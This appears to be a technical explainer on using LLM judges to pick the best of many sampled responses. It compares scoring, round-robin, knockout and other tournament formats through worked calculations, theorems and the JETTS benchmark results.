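# Choosing the best of many responses with an LLM judge: scores, pairwise comparisons and tournaments

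## How an LLM judge picks one response from many

A large language model (LLM) writes by drawing one token after another from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. Best-of-n selection, or reranking, uses this variation. A program sends one prompt to the model n times, collects the responses into a candidate pool and passes the pool to a selector, which returns the response it ranks highest. The selector can be an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate responses.

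The method is attractive because models often get a problem right at least once in several tries. The usual measure of this is Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled the runs of all the agents on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, and found a successful run for 98.9 percent of the tasks. Achieving that rate in practice would require an oracle, a selector that always picks the best candidate by the reference label. Pass@N is therefore an upper limit for any real selector, and a poor one can fall far below it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that sampling more solutions makes a correct one more likely, but the gain depends on selecting it.

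For some tasks, selecting a response is easy. In mathematics, a program can extract the final answers and return the most common one, and in programming, it can run the candidates against tests. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that majority voting needs an objective answer, and many tasks have none. Two summaries of a report, for example, will hardly ever match word for word, so a program can't count matching answers, and it can't run the summaries against tests either. Even when there is an objective answer, majority voting misses a correct answer that appears once among sixteen responses if a wrong answer appears more often. A judge that reads the candidates could in principle still find the correct one.

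### Judges that write, and reward models that output a number

The older kind of selector is the scalar reward model. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe the standard recipe. The model takes a query Q and an answer A and outputs one number, s(Q, A). Its training data consist of pairs in which one answer was the preferred one, and the Bradley–Terry model links the numbers to the preferences:

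$$P(A_1 \succ A_2) = \frac{e^{s(Q,A_1)}}{e^{s(Q,A_1)} + e^{s(Q,A_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns a higher probability to the preferences in the data. At selection time, the model scores each candidate once, and the highest-scoring one is chosen. Exact ties are rare because the scores are numbers with many decimal places. But the scores come without reasons, and the standard of quality behind them comes from the training data.

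A generative judge produces text. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) print the prompts for JETTS, their benchmark of judges. In the pairwise prompt, the judge is given an instruction and two responses, and must explain its reasoning and then answer "A" or "B". It may not answer that both or neither are good. In the rating prompt, the judge is given a single response, and must write feedback and then give a whole number from 1 to 5. An operator can change the criteria by editing the prompt. For programming problems, Zhou and colleagues told one judge to check first whether the code did what the instruction asked, and only then to compare how concise and readable it was. The ratings are coarse, however. If a judge rates ten responses on a five-point scale, at least two must get the same score, and if the top score is shared, the judge hasn't chosen between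 those responses.

Some judges are hybrids. Srivastava and colleagues train one model to read a query with two answers and output the single token "A" or "B", with no reasoning. Kwok and colleagues prompt an ordinary LLM but ignore the score it writes and use the probabilities it assigns to all the possible scores. Suppose a judge puts 60 percent on a 4 and 40 percent on a 5 for one response, and 90 percent on a 4 and 10 percent on a 3 for another. It would write a 4 both times, but the expected scores of 4.4 and 3.9 break the tie.

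### The formats

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of LLM judges, classifies them by input and output. The input can be one response (pointwise), two (pairwise) or more than two (listwise), and the output can be a score for each response, a ranking or a selection. Input and output vary independently. Singh and colleagues, for example, give the judge two solutions and ask it to score each from 1 to 10. A listwise judge could choose from the whole pool in one call, but Zhou and colleagues found no judge at the time that supported listwise reranking. Using a judge that takes one or two responses at a time requires deciding which calls to make and how to combine the results.

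Pointwise scoring is the simplest method to organise. The judge scores each response alone, and the response with the highest score wins. Zhou and colleagues try two versions of their five-point scale, one with no detailed criteria and one with a rubric that adds a point for each condition met. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) applies pointwise scoring to embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. Its judge answers "yes" or "no" several times for each proposed action, and the action's score is the fraction of "yes" answers. The usual objection to pointwise scoring is that the judge can't compare a response with the others when rating it. Singh and colleagues blame this missing reference point for high scores on plausible but wrong solutions.

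In a round-robin the judge compares every candidate with every other. That makes N(N − 1)/2 pairs for N candidates; each win earns a point and the response with most points is the pick. Judges tend to favour one position in the prompt, so Zhou and colleagues run each pair twice with the order swapped. If both runs favour the same response, it gets the point. If they disagree, each response gets half a point. (Li and colleagues list this swap, with disagreement counting as a tie, among the common prompting strategies for judges.)

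*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves a lemma that supports choosing the response with the most pairwise wins. Suppose a pool has at least one acceptable response and B unacceptable ones, and the judge always prefers the acceptable response when it compares one of each kind. Every acceptable response then has at least B wins. An unacceptable response can beat only the other B − 1 unacceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins. The response with the most wins is therefore acceptable, even if the verdicts between two acceptable responses, or two unacceptable ones, are arbitrary. The lemma requires the judge to make no mistakes on the mixed pairs, which is a demanding condition for a real judge.

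In a knockout, the program pairs the candidates at random and the judge picks a winner from each pair. The losers drop out and the winners form new pairs until one is left. Knockouts are older than LLM judges. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of algorithms that learn from noisy comparisons, describes one that halves the field each round. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a knockout because its judge accepts exactly two responses, and it can draw several verdicts per match and take the majority. It also proposes a round-robin with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for users who want a rating for every response and not just a winner. A knockout can also stop before only one candidate is left. *From What to Why* (2025), on choosing conditions for chemical reactions, starts with 5,000 candidates, has a panel of LLM agents vote on each match, reshuffles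 the winners after every round and stops when 50 remain. Its stated reason for avoiding scores is that absolute numbers are hard to calibrate across such different sets of conditions.

The sequential scan is the simplest way to use a pairwise judge. Srivastava and colleagues shuffle the N responses, compare the first with the second, then compare the winner with the third, and so on through the list, which takes N − 1 comparisons. To be chosen, the first response has to win every comparison, while the last needs to win only one.

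Swiss tournaments, again borrowed from chess, eliminate nobody. In each round the judge compares candidates whose records so far are similar. Singh and colleagues give a detailed version for a fixed budget of comparisons. A first phase pairs all the solutions at random, then finds further opponents, with scores as close as possible, for any solution that has had too few matches. In the second phase the program sorts the solutions by current score and pairs near neighbours, preferring pairs that have not met, until the budget runs out. The idea is that a match between near-equals tells you more than a match between the best candidate and the worst. Wins do not all count the same, either. If the judge rates two solutions r<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>j</sub> on the ten-point scale, the match has the weight

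$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9}, \tau\right)$$

where τ is a small floor that keeps near-ties from vanishing. A 9 against a 3 weighs 0.67 and a 6 against a 5 only 0.11. A solution's score is its weighted win rate, with a tie as half a win.

A pivot tournament devotes most of its comparisons to a few front-runners. Kwok and colleagues first arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours, once in first position and once in second, so that any preference for one position cancels on average. The k candidates with the best results become the pivots. Every other candidate is then compared with each pivot, and the pivots are compared with one another. The candidate with the highest average over all its comparisons wins. Results are averaged because pivots are compared more often than the rest. Kwok and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert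 the gap between two scores into a probability of winning, and add up these probabilities rather than counting wins and losses.

### One pool, three formats

An invented example shows how the format can change the pick. A tenant asks how to end a lease early, and the model writes four responses. Q is the greedy response, which the model produces by taking the most probable token at every step, and P, R and S are sampled. A lawyer has graded the responses from 0 to 1, giving P 0.9, Q 0.8, R 0.7 and S 0.2. The judge can't see these grades.

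With pointwise scoring from 1 to 5, the judge gives P, Q and R a 4 each and S a 2. The program breaks the three-way tie at random, so the average quality of the pick is 0.8.

The same judge draws finer distinctions when it compares responses in pairs. It prefers P to Q, Q to R, and all three to S, in either order. But between P and R, it picks whichever it reads first. A round-robin that runs each pair in both orders therefore gives P and R half a point each for their comparison. P, whose quality is 0.9, wins with 2.5 points, followed by Q with 2, R with 1.5 and S with 0.

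In a knockout, the draw is random and the judge compares each pair once, again with the two responses in random order. There are three equally likely draws. If P meets S and Q meets R, P and Q advance and P wins the final. If P meets R and Q meets S, Q advances, and the judge picks whichever of P and R it sees first. P would then beat Q in the final, but R would lose to Q. If P meets Q and R meets S, P and R advance, and the judge picks whichever it sees first in the final. Overall, P wins two times in three, and Q and R win one time in six each, so the winner's average quality is 0.85.

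### Measuring the pick

Researchers use several yardsticks for such results. Zhou and colleagues define normalized helpfulness, which is the judge's gain over the greedy response as a share of the oracle's gain over it:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

Each p is an average performance over a dataset. A judge with h below zero does harm, because one could have kept the greedy response and saved the trouble. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures from a random pick instead and calls the result recovery:

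$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{E[O_{\text{judge}}] - E[O_{\text{random}}]}{E[O_{\text{oracle}}] - E[O_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here O is the reference label of the selected response and E the average. Landesberg also reports top-1 accuracy, the probability that the judge's first choice is the oracle's first choice. With S<sub>i</sub> for the judge's score of candidate i and O<sub>i</sub> for its reference label, and with random tie-breaking, this is

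$$\text{Top-1 accuracy} = P\left(\arg\max_i S_i = \arg\max_i O_i\right)$$

For the tenant's question, the greedy response has a quality of 0.8, a random pick averages 0.65 and the oracle gets 0.9. If that prompt were the whole dataset, the results would be as follows.

| Format | Average quality of the pick | Normalized helpfulness | Recovery | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.80 | 0 | 60% | 33% |
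| Knockout | 0.85 | 0.5 | 80% | 67% |
| Round-robin | 0.90 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In the pointwise row, the same picks show no useful gain over the greedy response but a respectable gain over a random one, so a reported gain means little without its baseline. Top-1 accuracy ignores how much worse a wrong pick is than the best response, and even random picks score above zero on it. Landesberg gives the example of four candidates with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties all four, the pick is random and its quality averages 0.74. The judge's top-1 accuracy is still 25%, even though its recovery is zero.

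Testing a judge by its reranking gain takes little work because only the final responses need labels, and people don't have to check each score or verdict the judge gives along the way. Zhou and colleagues generated and graded most of their responses once, then reused them for every judge in the benchmark.

The gain depends on both the judge and the format. All three rows of the table describe one judge, and their order does not carry over to other cases. If that judge had reliably mistaken R's confident tone for quality, R would have collected three points and the round-robin would have returned a response worth 0.7 every time, which is less than the random tie-break got. Landesberg also found with real data that a fixed judge's recovery can change a good deal with the format. The JETTS leaderboard lists each judge's best result among the formats it supports, and some judges support only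 one. Themis, which can only rate single responses, comes last of the ten judges in reranking, and we cannot tell from its rank how much of that is due to Themis and how much to the rating format.

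## What calculation says about the accuracy and cost of each format

A calculation can separate the effect of the format from that of the judge by assuming a fixed judge. Suppose a judge picks the correct response from a pair with probability p, and its errors are independent between calls. The cost, the delay and the chance of a correct final pick then depend only on the format.

### Calls, tokens and delay

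Pointwise scoring of N candidates takes N judge calls. A knockout takes N − 1, because each match eliminates one candidate. A round-robin takes N(N − 1)/2, one for every pair. For 16 candidates, these formats take 16, 15 and 120 calls, and showing each pair in both orders doubles the knockout to 30 and the round-robin to 240. The pivot tournament of Kwok and colleagues falls between the knockout and the round-robin. Its opening ring takes N comparisons, and k pivots add at most k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 more, so two pivots among 16 candidates take 45 comparisons in total, or slightly fewer.

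Call counts make the knockout look cheaper than it is, since a pairwise call has to read two responses. Let the instructions and the question take q tokens (words or pieces of words), each response L tokens and the judge's written verdict v tokens. The totals are

$$T_{\text{pointwise}} = N(q + L + v)$$

$$T_{\text{knockout}} = (N-1)(q + 2L + v)$$

$$T_{\text{round-robin}} = \frac{N(N-1)}{2}(q + 2L + v)$$

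With q = 200, L = 1,000 and v = 300, judging the 16 candidates takes 24,000 tokens with pointwise scoring, 37,500 with a knockout and 300,000 with a round-robin. The knockout uses 56 percent more tokens than pointwise scoring, even though it makes one fewer call. The difference shrinks if the judge reasons at length before it answers. At v = 5,000, the knockout uses only 9 percent more tokens, because the judge then writes most of them.

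Delay depends on how many calls have to wait for earlier ones. All 16 scores can run at once, and so can all 120 comparisons of a round-robin. A knockout can't start a round until the previous one has finished, so it needs log<sub>2</sub> N rounds, or four for 16 candidates. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a knockout in which one LLM can both write and judge the candidates. In its analysis, the total delay given enough machines is the time of one generation plus log<sub>2</sub> N times the time of one comparison. Repeating a comparison K times and taking the majority adds calls but no delay, because the votes can run in parallel. A sequential scan is the slowest format because its 15 comparisons have to run one after another.

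### How long a correct response survives

Suppose one of 16 candidates is correct, and the judge prefers it to any wrong one with probability p = 0.8. To win a knockout, the correct response has to win four matches in a row, which happens with probability 0.8<sup>4</sup> = 0.41. How the judge ranks the 15 wrong responses doesn't affect this result, because the correct one has the same chance against each of them.

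Three votes per match help a good deal. The majority is right if all three votes are right or exactly two are:

$$p_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.896$$

The correct response now survives with probability 0.896<sup>4</sup> = 0.64, and the tournament takes 45 calls. Two votes are no more accurate than one. If the program breaks a 1–1 split at random, the chance of the right winner is p<sup>2</sup> + p(1 − p), which equals p. In the general formula that Chen and colleagues give for K votes, every even number is likewise exactly as accurate as the odd number below it, so four votes are no more accurate than three. Their experiments use two or four votes per match. An even number lets the program show each order equally often, which matters for a judge with position bias, but the added vote does not reduce random error.

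Accuracy also depends on the shape of the bracket. In a sequential scan, the correct response's chance of winning depends on its place in the list. Averaged over all places, that chance is 0.24, compared with 0.41 in a knockout with the same 15 calls. Adler, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Random Knockout Tournaments*, compare formats that draw the players of each round at random. They prove that when one player is stronger than the rest and the rest are equal, a balanced bracket gives the strongest player the best chance of winning, and playing a single match per round gives the worst. With ten candidates, a balanced bracket has two matches in the first round, followed by a normal bracket of eight. They only conjecture that the same result holds for rivals of unequal strength.

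Usually more than one candidate is correct. Let c be the chance that a candidate at some stage of the knockout is correct. The winner of a match is correct if both candidates were, or if one was and the judge chose it:

$$c' = c^2 + 2c(1-c)p$$

Starting from c = 0.5 with p = 0.8, four rounds give 0.65, 0.79, 0.89 and 0.95. Rearranging the formula shows where the gain comes from:

$$c' - c = (2p - 1)\,c(1-c)$$

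A judge that guesses (p = 0.5) leaves c unchanged, and one that is wrong more often than right lowers it in every round. The gain from a round is largest when half the candidates are correct and small when almost all or almost none are. The formula assumes that candidates are independent, so it includes the risk that none is correct. If each of 16 candidates has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct, four rounds raise c to 0.33. This is lower than the 0.41 for a pool with exactly one correct response, because 36 percent of the pools with independent candidates contain none.

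### Four candidates: three calls or six

A round-robin uses more information than a knockout, but with four candidates it is no more accurate if one is correct, the judge chooses at random between wrong ones, and the program breaks ties at random.

In the knockout, the correct response must win two matches, so it succeeds with probability p<sup>2</sup>. In the round-robin, it plays three matches, and there are three cases to check.

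If it wins all three, with probability p<sup>3</sup>, nobody can match its score and it is the pick.

If it wins two, with probability 3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p), one wrong response X has beaten it. X then plays the other two wrong responses. One time in four X wins both and takes the tournament with three points. Half the time X wins one and draws level on two points, and in half of these cases a third response gets two points as well, so the correct response wins the tie-break with an average probability of 5/12. In the remaining quarter X loses both, one of the others has two points, and the tie-break is a coin toss. Altogether the correct response succeeds with probability

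$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{5}{12} + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$$

If the correct response wins one match or none, the wrong responses share at least five of the six points, so one of them has at least two and finishes ahead of the correct response.

The total is p<sup>3</sup> + 3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p)/3 = p<sup>2</sup>, so the round-robin, with six calls, is exactly as accurate as the knockout with three.

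The equality doesn't last as the pool grows. With 16 candidates and p = 0.8, the correct response wins 12 of its 15 matches on average, while a wrong one wins 7.2. The round-robin then returns the correct response with probability about 0.77, compared with 0.41 for the knockout. But it takes eight times as many calls as the knockout, and 105 of its 120 comparisons are between two wrong responses. A knockout with seven votes per match takes 105 calls and returns the correct response with probability 0.87.

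### When one comparison beats two scores

To bring pointwise scoring into the calculation, we need a model of a noisy score. The usual one gives each response a true quality and adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub>. If two responses differ in quality by g, separate scores put them in the right order with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c}\right)$$

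where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because both scores carry an error. For a direct comparison, the Thurstone model adds a single error with standard deviation σ<sub>o</sub> to the difference, so the judge is right with probability Φ(g/σ<sub>o</sub>). The comparison is therefore more accurate when σ<sub>o</sub> is less than √2 σ<sub>c</sub>. With g = 1 and σ<sub>c</sub> = 1, two scores get the order right 76 percent of the time. A comparison with σ<sub>o</sub> = 1 is right 84 percent of the time, but one with σ<sub>o</sub> = 1.5 only 75 percent.

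Comparing two items directly should be less noisy than scoring them separately. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that evaluators may be strict or generous, and that their strictness can change over time. If an evaluator's strictness changes between two separate scores, the change adds error to the difference between them, whereas in a direct comparison the same strictness applies to both items and cancels.

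Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether people make fewer errors when comparing items directly or when scoring them. They gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 per task, and asked some for numbers and others for comparisons. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparison had fewer errors in all seven tasks. The error rates were 17 percent for comparison against 46 percent for scoring when judging distances between cities, and 6 against 18 for the areas of circles. The gap was smaller for counting spelling mistakes, at 40 against 46. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one first. They were also faster at comparing than at scoring, whereas an LLM judge has more to read when it compares.

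This may not carry over to LLM judges, though some designers of judges assume that it does. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a critic to distinguish expert answers from a model's own. They replaced a critic that was given one answer with one that is given both, reasoning that a single answer with no reference to compare it with gets harder to classify as the model improves.

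Scores can be reused, so 16 scores put all 120 pairs in order, and the method with less noise on one pair isn't necessarily better overall. Shah and colleagues prove that when the quality of d items is estimated from n measurements, the error is proportional to d/n with either method, and comparisons are better if their noise is low enough. Scores have an average squared error of exactly dσ<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup>/n, where σ<sub>c</sub> is the noise in a score. The upper bound for comparisons is at least 80 times dσ<sub>o</sub><sup>2</sup>/n, where σ<sub>o</sub> is the noise in a comparison, so the theorem guarantees an advantage only if σ<sub>o</sub> is below about a ninth of σ<sub>c</sub>. The true threshold may be much easier to meet, because the theorem's lower bound for comparisons is far smaller than its upper bound.

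The table below compares the two methods for selection, which needs only the top response. In this example, one of 16 candidates is correct, the wrong ones are equally good, and the judge ranks a correct response above a wrong one 80 percent of the time, whether it compares the two once or scores each separately. The token counts use the lengths given above.

| Procedure | Calls | Successive rounds | Tokens | Chance of a correct pick |
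|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential scan, one vote | 15 | 15 | 37,500 | 0.24 |
| One score per response | 16 | 1 | 24,000 | 0.32 |
| Knockout, one vote | 15 | 4 | 37,500 | 0.41 |
| Knockout, three votes | 45 | 4 | 112,500 | 0.64 |
| Round-robin, one vote | 120 | 1 | 300,000 | about 0.77 |
| Knockout, seven votes | 105 | 4 | 262,500 | 0.87 |
| Average of seven scores | 112 | 1 | 168,000 | 0.89 |

Scoring each response once is less accurate than a knockout because a wrong response can win with one lucky score, while in a knockout it has to get lucky in every match. Averaging seven scores per response removes most of that luck and makes pointwise scoring slightly more accurate than the best tournament in the table, and it costs much less. If errors are independent and equally common in both methods, a gain from switching to a tournament may come mostly from the additional calls. The calculation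 does favour pointwise scoring by letting scores take any value, whereas a judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 5 would tie many of the candidates.

### What the theorems guarantee

The published results replace the single number p with weaker assumptions. The strictest is in the round-robin lemma from *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, which requires the judge to be right on every mixed pair (one acceptable response and one unacceptable). If one of 16 responses is correct, there are 15 mixed pairs, and a judge with p = 0.8 gets them all right only 3.5 percent of the time. The round-robin still picks the correct response about 77 percent of the time, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

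The same paper calculates how accurate a judge must be to meet it. Half of the permitted failure rate is for pools without an acceptable response, and the other half is for judging errors on any of the pairs. If each response is acceptable with probability 0.1 and the overall failure rate may be 10 percent, the formula gives 30 candidates. They form 435 pairs, and the chance that a random pair contains one acceptable and one unacceptable response and the judge picks the wrong one has to be below about 1 in 8,700. A larger pool is more likely to contain an acceptable response, but it also has more pairs that the judge could get wrong.

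#### Rankings behind the noise

Research on dueling bandits, which are algorithms that learn from noisy comparisons, takes errors for granted and asks for some order behind them. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, assume that the items have a true ranking. Write Δ<sub>AB</sub> for the probability that A beats B, minus one half. For any A ranked above B and B above C, they require

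$$\Delta_{AC} \geq \max(\Delta_{AB}, \Delta_{BC}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{AC} \leq \Delta_{AB} + \Delta_{BC}$$

The first condition is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the best of three responses to beat the worst at least as often as the best beats the middle one and at least as often as the middle one beats the worst. The second is the stochastic triangle inequality.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm KNOCKOUT returns an item that the best one beats with probability at most 1/2 + ε. It needs on the order of (n/ε<sup>2</sup>) log(1/δ) comparisons for n items. The algorithm repeats comparisons enough times to ensure that the best remaining item loses only to one that is nearly as good. Each round may lose a little quality, but the triangle inequality keeps the total loss within the sum of the losses from each round. The algorithm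 permits a smaller loss in each successive round, so that the sum stays below ε. For unconstrained preferences, Falahatgar and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the number of comparisons has to grow with n<sup>2</sup>, as it does in a round-robin.

The algorithm's constants are far too large for LLM judges. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it may need about 5,100 comparisons for one first-round pair, although it stops early when one item is clearly ahead. An LLM tournament can still repeat comparisons more often in later rounds, where few pairs remain. With 16 candidates and p = 0.8, a schedule of one vote per pair in the first round, three in the second, five in the semi-finals and seven in the final takes 37 calls and keeps the correct response with probability 0.65. Using three votes per pair in every round takes 45 calls and keeps it with probability 0.64.

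Other algorithms make weaker assumptions. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* describes a sequential scan that assumes only strong stochastic transitivity, and the number of comparisons it needs also grows in proportion to n. It repeats each match until the better item is clear, which removes the handicap that the scan has when a single vote decides each match. The survey also lists a single-elimination tournament that assumes only a total order, meaning that the better of two items wins more often than not. The number of comparisons the tournament needs rises steeply when the two best items are close.

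*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studies a different task, estimating the win probabilities of all pairs. It compares strong transitivity with two progressively looser conditions, moderate and weak transitivity, and proves that neither of these allows useful estimates. A judge with a preference cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) violates even weak transitivity.

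#### The knockout scaling law

Chen and colleagues drop the ranking altogether and divide responses into correct and incorrect. They assume that the model writes a correct response with some probability p<sub>gen</sub> above zero, and that the judge is right with probability at least p, above one half, on every mixed pair. Then a knockout with K votes per match fails with probability

$$P(\text{failure}) \leq (1 - p_{\text{gen}})^N + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil\, e^{-2K(p - 0.5)^2}$$

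The first term is the chance that all N candidates are wrong. The second bounds the chance that a wrong response wins even though at least one candidate is correct. To derive it, we follow a correct response up the bracket. When it meets a wrong response, it advances if a majority of the K votes is right, and Hoeffding's inequality (which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value) bounds the chance that it isn't. If two correct responses meet, we follow whichever wins. The path has at most log<sub>2</sub> N matches, and summing the bounds over them gives the second term.

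In a second theorem, K is fixed and only N increases. The failure rate then falls as a power of N. The theorem uses the recursion for c, which approaches 1 as rounds are added.

Both theorems overestimate how many votes or candidates are needed. For 16 candidates and p = 0.8, the first theorem requires 25 votes per match to bring the second term below 5 percent, but an exact calculation shows that 11 are enough. If half of all responses are correct and each match gets one vote, the second theorem guarantees 99 percent accuracy with 2,048 candidates, but the recursion shows that 64 are enough.

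The experiments fit the theory fairly well. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 rose from 45 to 55 percent as the pool grew to 64 responses. This is well short of 100 percent, but the theorem covers only questions on which the judge meets the assumption. Chen and colleagues reran the tournament on questions where the judge had been right on most mixed pairs, leaving out those that the models always solved. On these questions, accuracy rose from 55 to 80 percent before levelling off. The paper reports no error bars, and the models are now old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current models. The difference between the two sets of questions is more useful because it shows how much the tournament's accuracy depends on the judge's accuracy on each question.

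#### When the two formats disagree

The same paper analyses a league, in which each candidate meets K randomly drawn opponents and the candidate with the highest average win rate is chosen. In a round-robin, every candidate meets every other. In the experiments with 16 candidates, a league with four or five opponents per candidate was enough to match a round-robin. The league needs a different assumption, that some correct responses have a higher average win rate than any wrong one. Two small examples in the paper show that neither assumption implies the other.

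In both examples the model writes the correct answer A with probability 0.2, a wrong answer B with probability 0.2 and a wrong answer C with probability 0.6. In the first, the judge prefers A to either wrong answer 60 percent of the time, but prefers B to C 90 percent of the time. A's average win rate is 0.58 and B's is 0.72, because B usually beats C, which is the most common answer. A large league therefore returns B. In a knockout, A's share of the remaining candidates grows every round, but with 16 candidates it reaches only 0.35.

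This also shows that the winner of a round-robin can depend on how repeated votes are counted. If all votes are averaged, B wins. If each match instead gives one point to the answer with the majority of votes, then with enough votes A wins all its matches against wrong answers, so by the lemma A wins the round-robin.

In the second example, the judge prefers A to C 90 percent of the time, prefers B to A 60 percent of the time and has no preference between B and C. A has the highest average win rate, 0.72, so a large league selects it. In the knockout, the recursion gives A a chance of winning that rises to 0.58 with 16 candidates and peaks at 0.63 with 64. With more candidates than that, it falls, because by the later rounds C has almost disappeared and most of the remaining opponents are copies of B, which usually beats A.

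Strong stochastic transitivity rules out both examples. In the first, A beats B and B beats C 90 percent of the time, so A would have to beat C at least that often, but it wins only 60 percent of the time.

### Errors that repeat

Extra votes per match help only if the judge's errors vary from vote to vote. Two judges can both be right 80 percent of the time, one with an 80 percent chance of being right on every vote, the other always right on four fifths of pairs and always wrong on the rest. In a knockout of 16 responses with one vote per match, either judge keeps the correct response with probability 0.41, if the second judge's bad pairs fall at random. With seven votes per match, the probability rises to 0.87 for the first judge but stays at 0.41 for the second, which gives the same verdict all seven times.

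Between these extremes, more votes can lower accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 95 percent of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 35 percent of the time on the rest. Its accuracy with one vote is again 80 percent. Three votes raise it to 81.5 percent, but with five it drops to 80.8, and with very many it falls to 75, because the majority is then always right on the easy pairs and always wrong on the hard ones. Chen and colleagues therefore need p to be above one half on every mixed pair, not just on average. Their judge also ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model give nearly the same output each time, so repeated calls were likely to repeat its mistakes.

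Averaging scores has the same weakness. If a judge overrates a confident tone, it will do so in all seven scores, and the 0.89 in the table can fall as low as 0.32. The round-robin keeps its 0.77 with either of the first two judges, because it compares each pair only once and spreads its calls over different opponents. It was a poor use of 120 calls when all errors were random, but it is the best procedure in the table when errors are fixed but differ from pair to pair. Only experiments can show how common fixed errors are, by splitting a judge's error into bias and variance. No format helps if the judge dislikes a feature of the correct response, such as its plain style, and marks it down against every opponent.

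Adding a different judge can sometimes help. Chen and colleagues give the example of a problem on which one model is right 70 percent of the time and a second can only guess, so it is right 50 percent of the time. If the votes are split evenly between them, the average is 60 percent, and with enough votes the majority is almost certain to be right. But if the second model were right only 20 percent of the time, the average would be 45 percent, and extra votes would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

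## Benchmarks that rerank the same responses by scores and by pairs

The calculations so far assumed that the judge's accuracy was known and did not depend on the format. Real judges may be better or worse at comparing responses than at rating them. Benchmarks can check this by applying several formats to the same candidate pools. JETTS does so for ten judges, and the raw accuracies that Zhou and colleagues publish also give some clues about why the formats differ.

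### The design of JETTS

For each prompt, a generator produces ten responses, one by greedy decoding and nine by random sampling. The generators are eight open models with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. Four of them generate responses for every dataset, while two mathematics specialists and two programming specialists do so only for datasets in their own subjects.

The mathematics datasets are GSM8k (1,319 school-level word problems), the hardest level of MATH (1,324 problems) and CHAMP (270 competition problems). A program checks the answers to GSM8k and MATH, and GPT-4o grades the answers to CHAMP. In programming, a response is correct if its code passes the tests in HumanEval+ (164 problems), MBPP+ (378) or BigCodeBench (1,140). The other two datasets test instruction following. AlpacaEval has 805 requests, and GPT-4 Turbo decides whether each response is better than one of its own. IFEval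 has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check.

All ten judges are models from 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned to evaluate responses. Four accept only pairs, one (Themis) accepts only single responses, and five accept both. For each prompt, rating takes ten calls and the round-robin takes 90, because the judge sees all 45 pairs in both orders. The five-point scale is called the Likert scale when it has no detailed criteria and the additive scale when it includes the rubric.

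### How much the judges helped

The leaderboard averages normalized helpfulness over all 44 combinations of dataset and generator, using each judge's best format.

| Selector | Accepts | Normalized helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | pairs | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | both | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | single responses | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | pairs | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | pairs | 0.039 |
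| SFR-Judge 8B | both | 0.035 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | both | 0.013 |
| Greedy response | – | 0 |
| OffsetBias 8B | pairs | −0.020 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | both | −0.079 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | both | −0.107 |
| Themis 8B | single responses | −0.149 |
| Random pick | – | −0.193 |

Even the best judges achieve less than a fifth of the oracle's gain over the greedy response, and four of the ten do worse than the greedy response. The random pick shows how much a judge has to make up before it helps at all, because a sampled response is on average worse than the greedy one. (Zhou and colleagues also developed SFR-Judge, so they are not neutral about its place in the table.)

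A judge's size matters more here than on RewardBench, an older benchmark of ready-made pairs. The two Skywork-Critic models score only about four percentage points apart there. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench's pairs combine responses from different models, so a judge can often find the better one by its style. In best-of-n selection, all the candidates come from one model and look much more alike.

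With few exceptions, the judges helped most with instruction following, helped less with mathematics, and mostly lowered performance in programming. These are averages, and the results differed widely between datasets. With pairwise comparison, the judges helped on GSM8k and MATH but not on CHAMP. They helped on AlpacaEval in every format but did not help on IFEval in any format.

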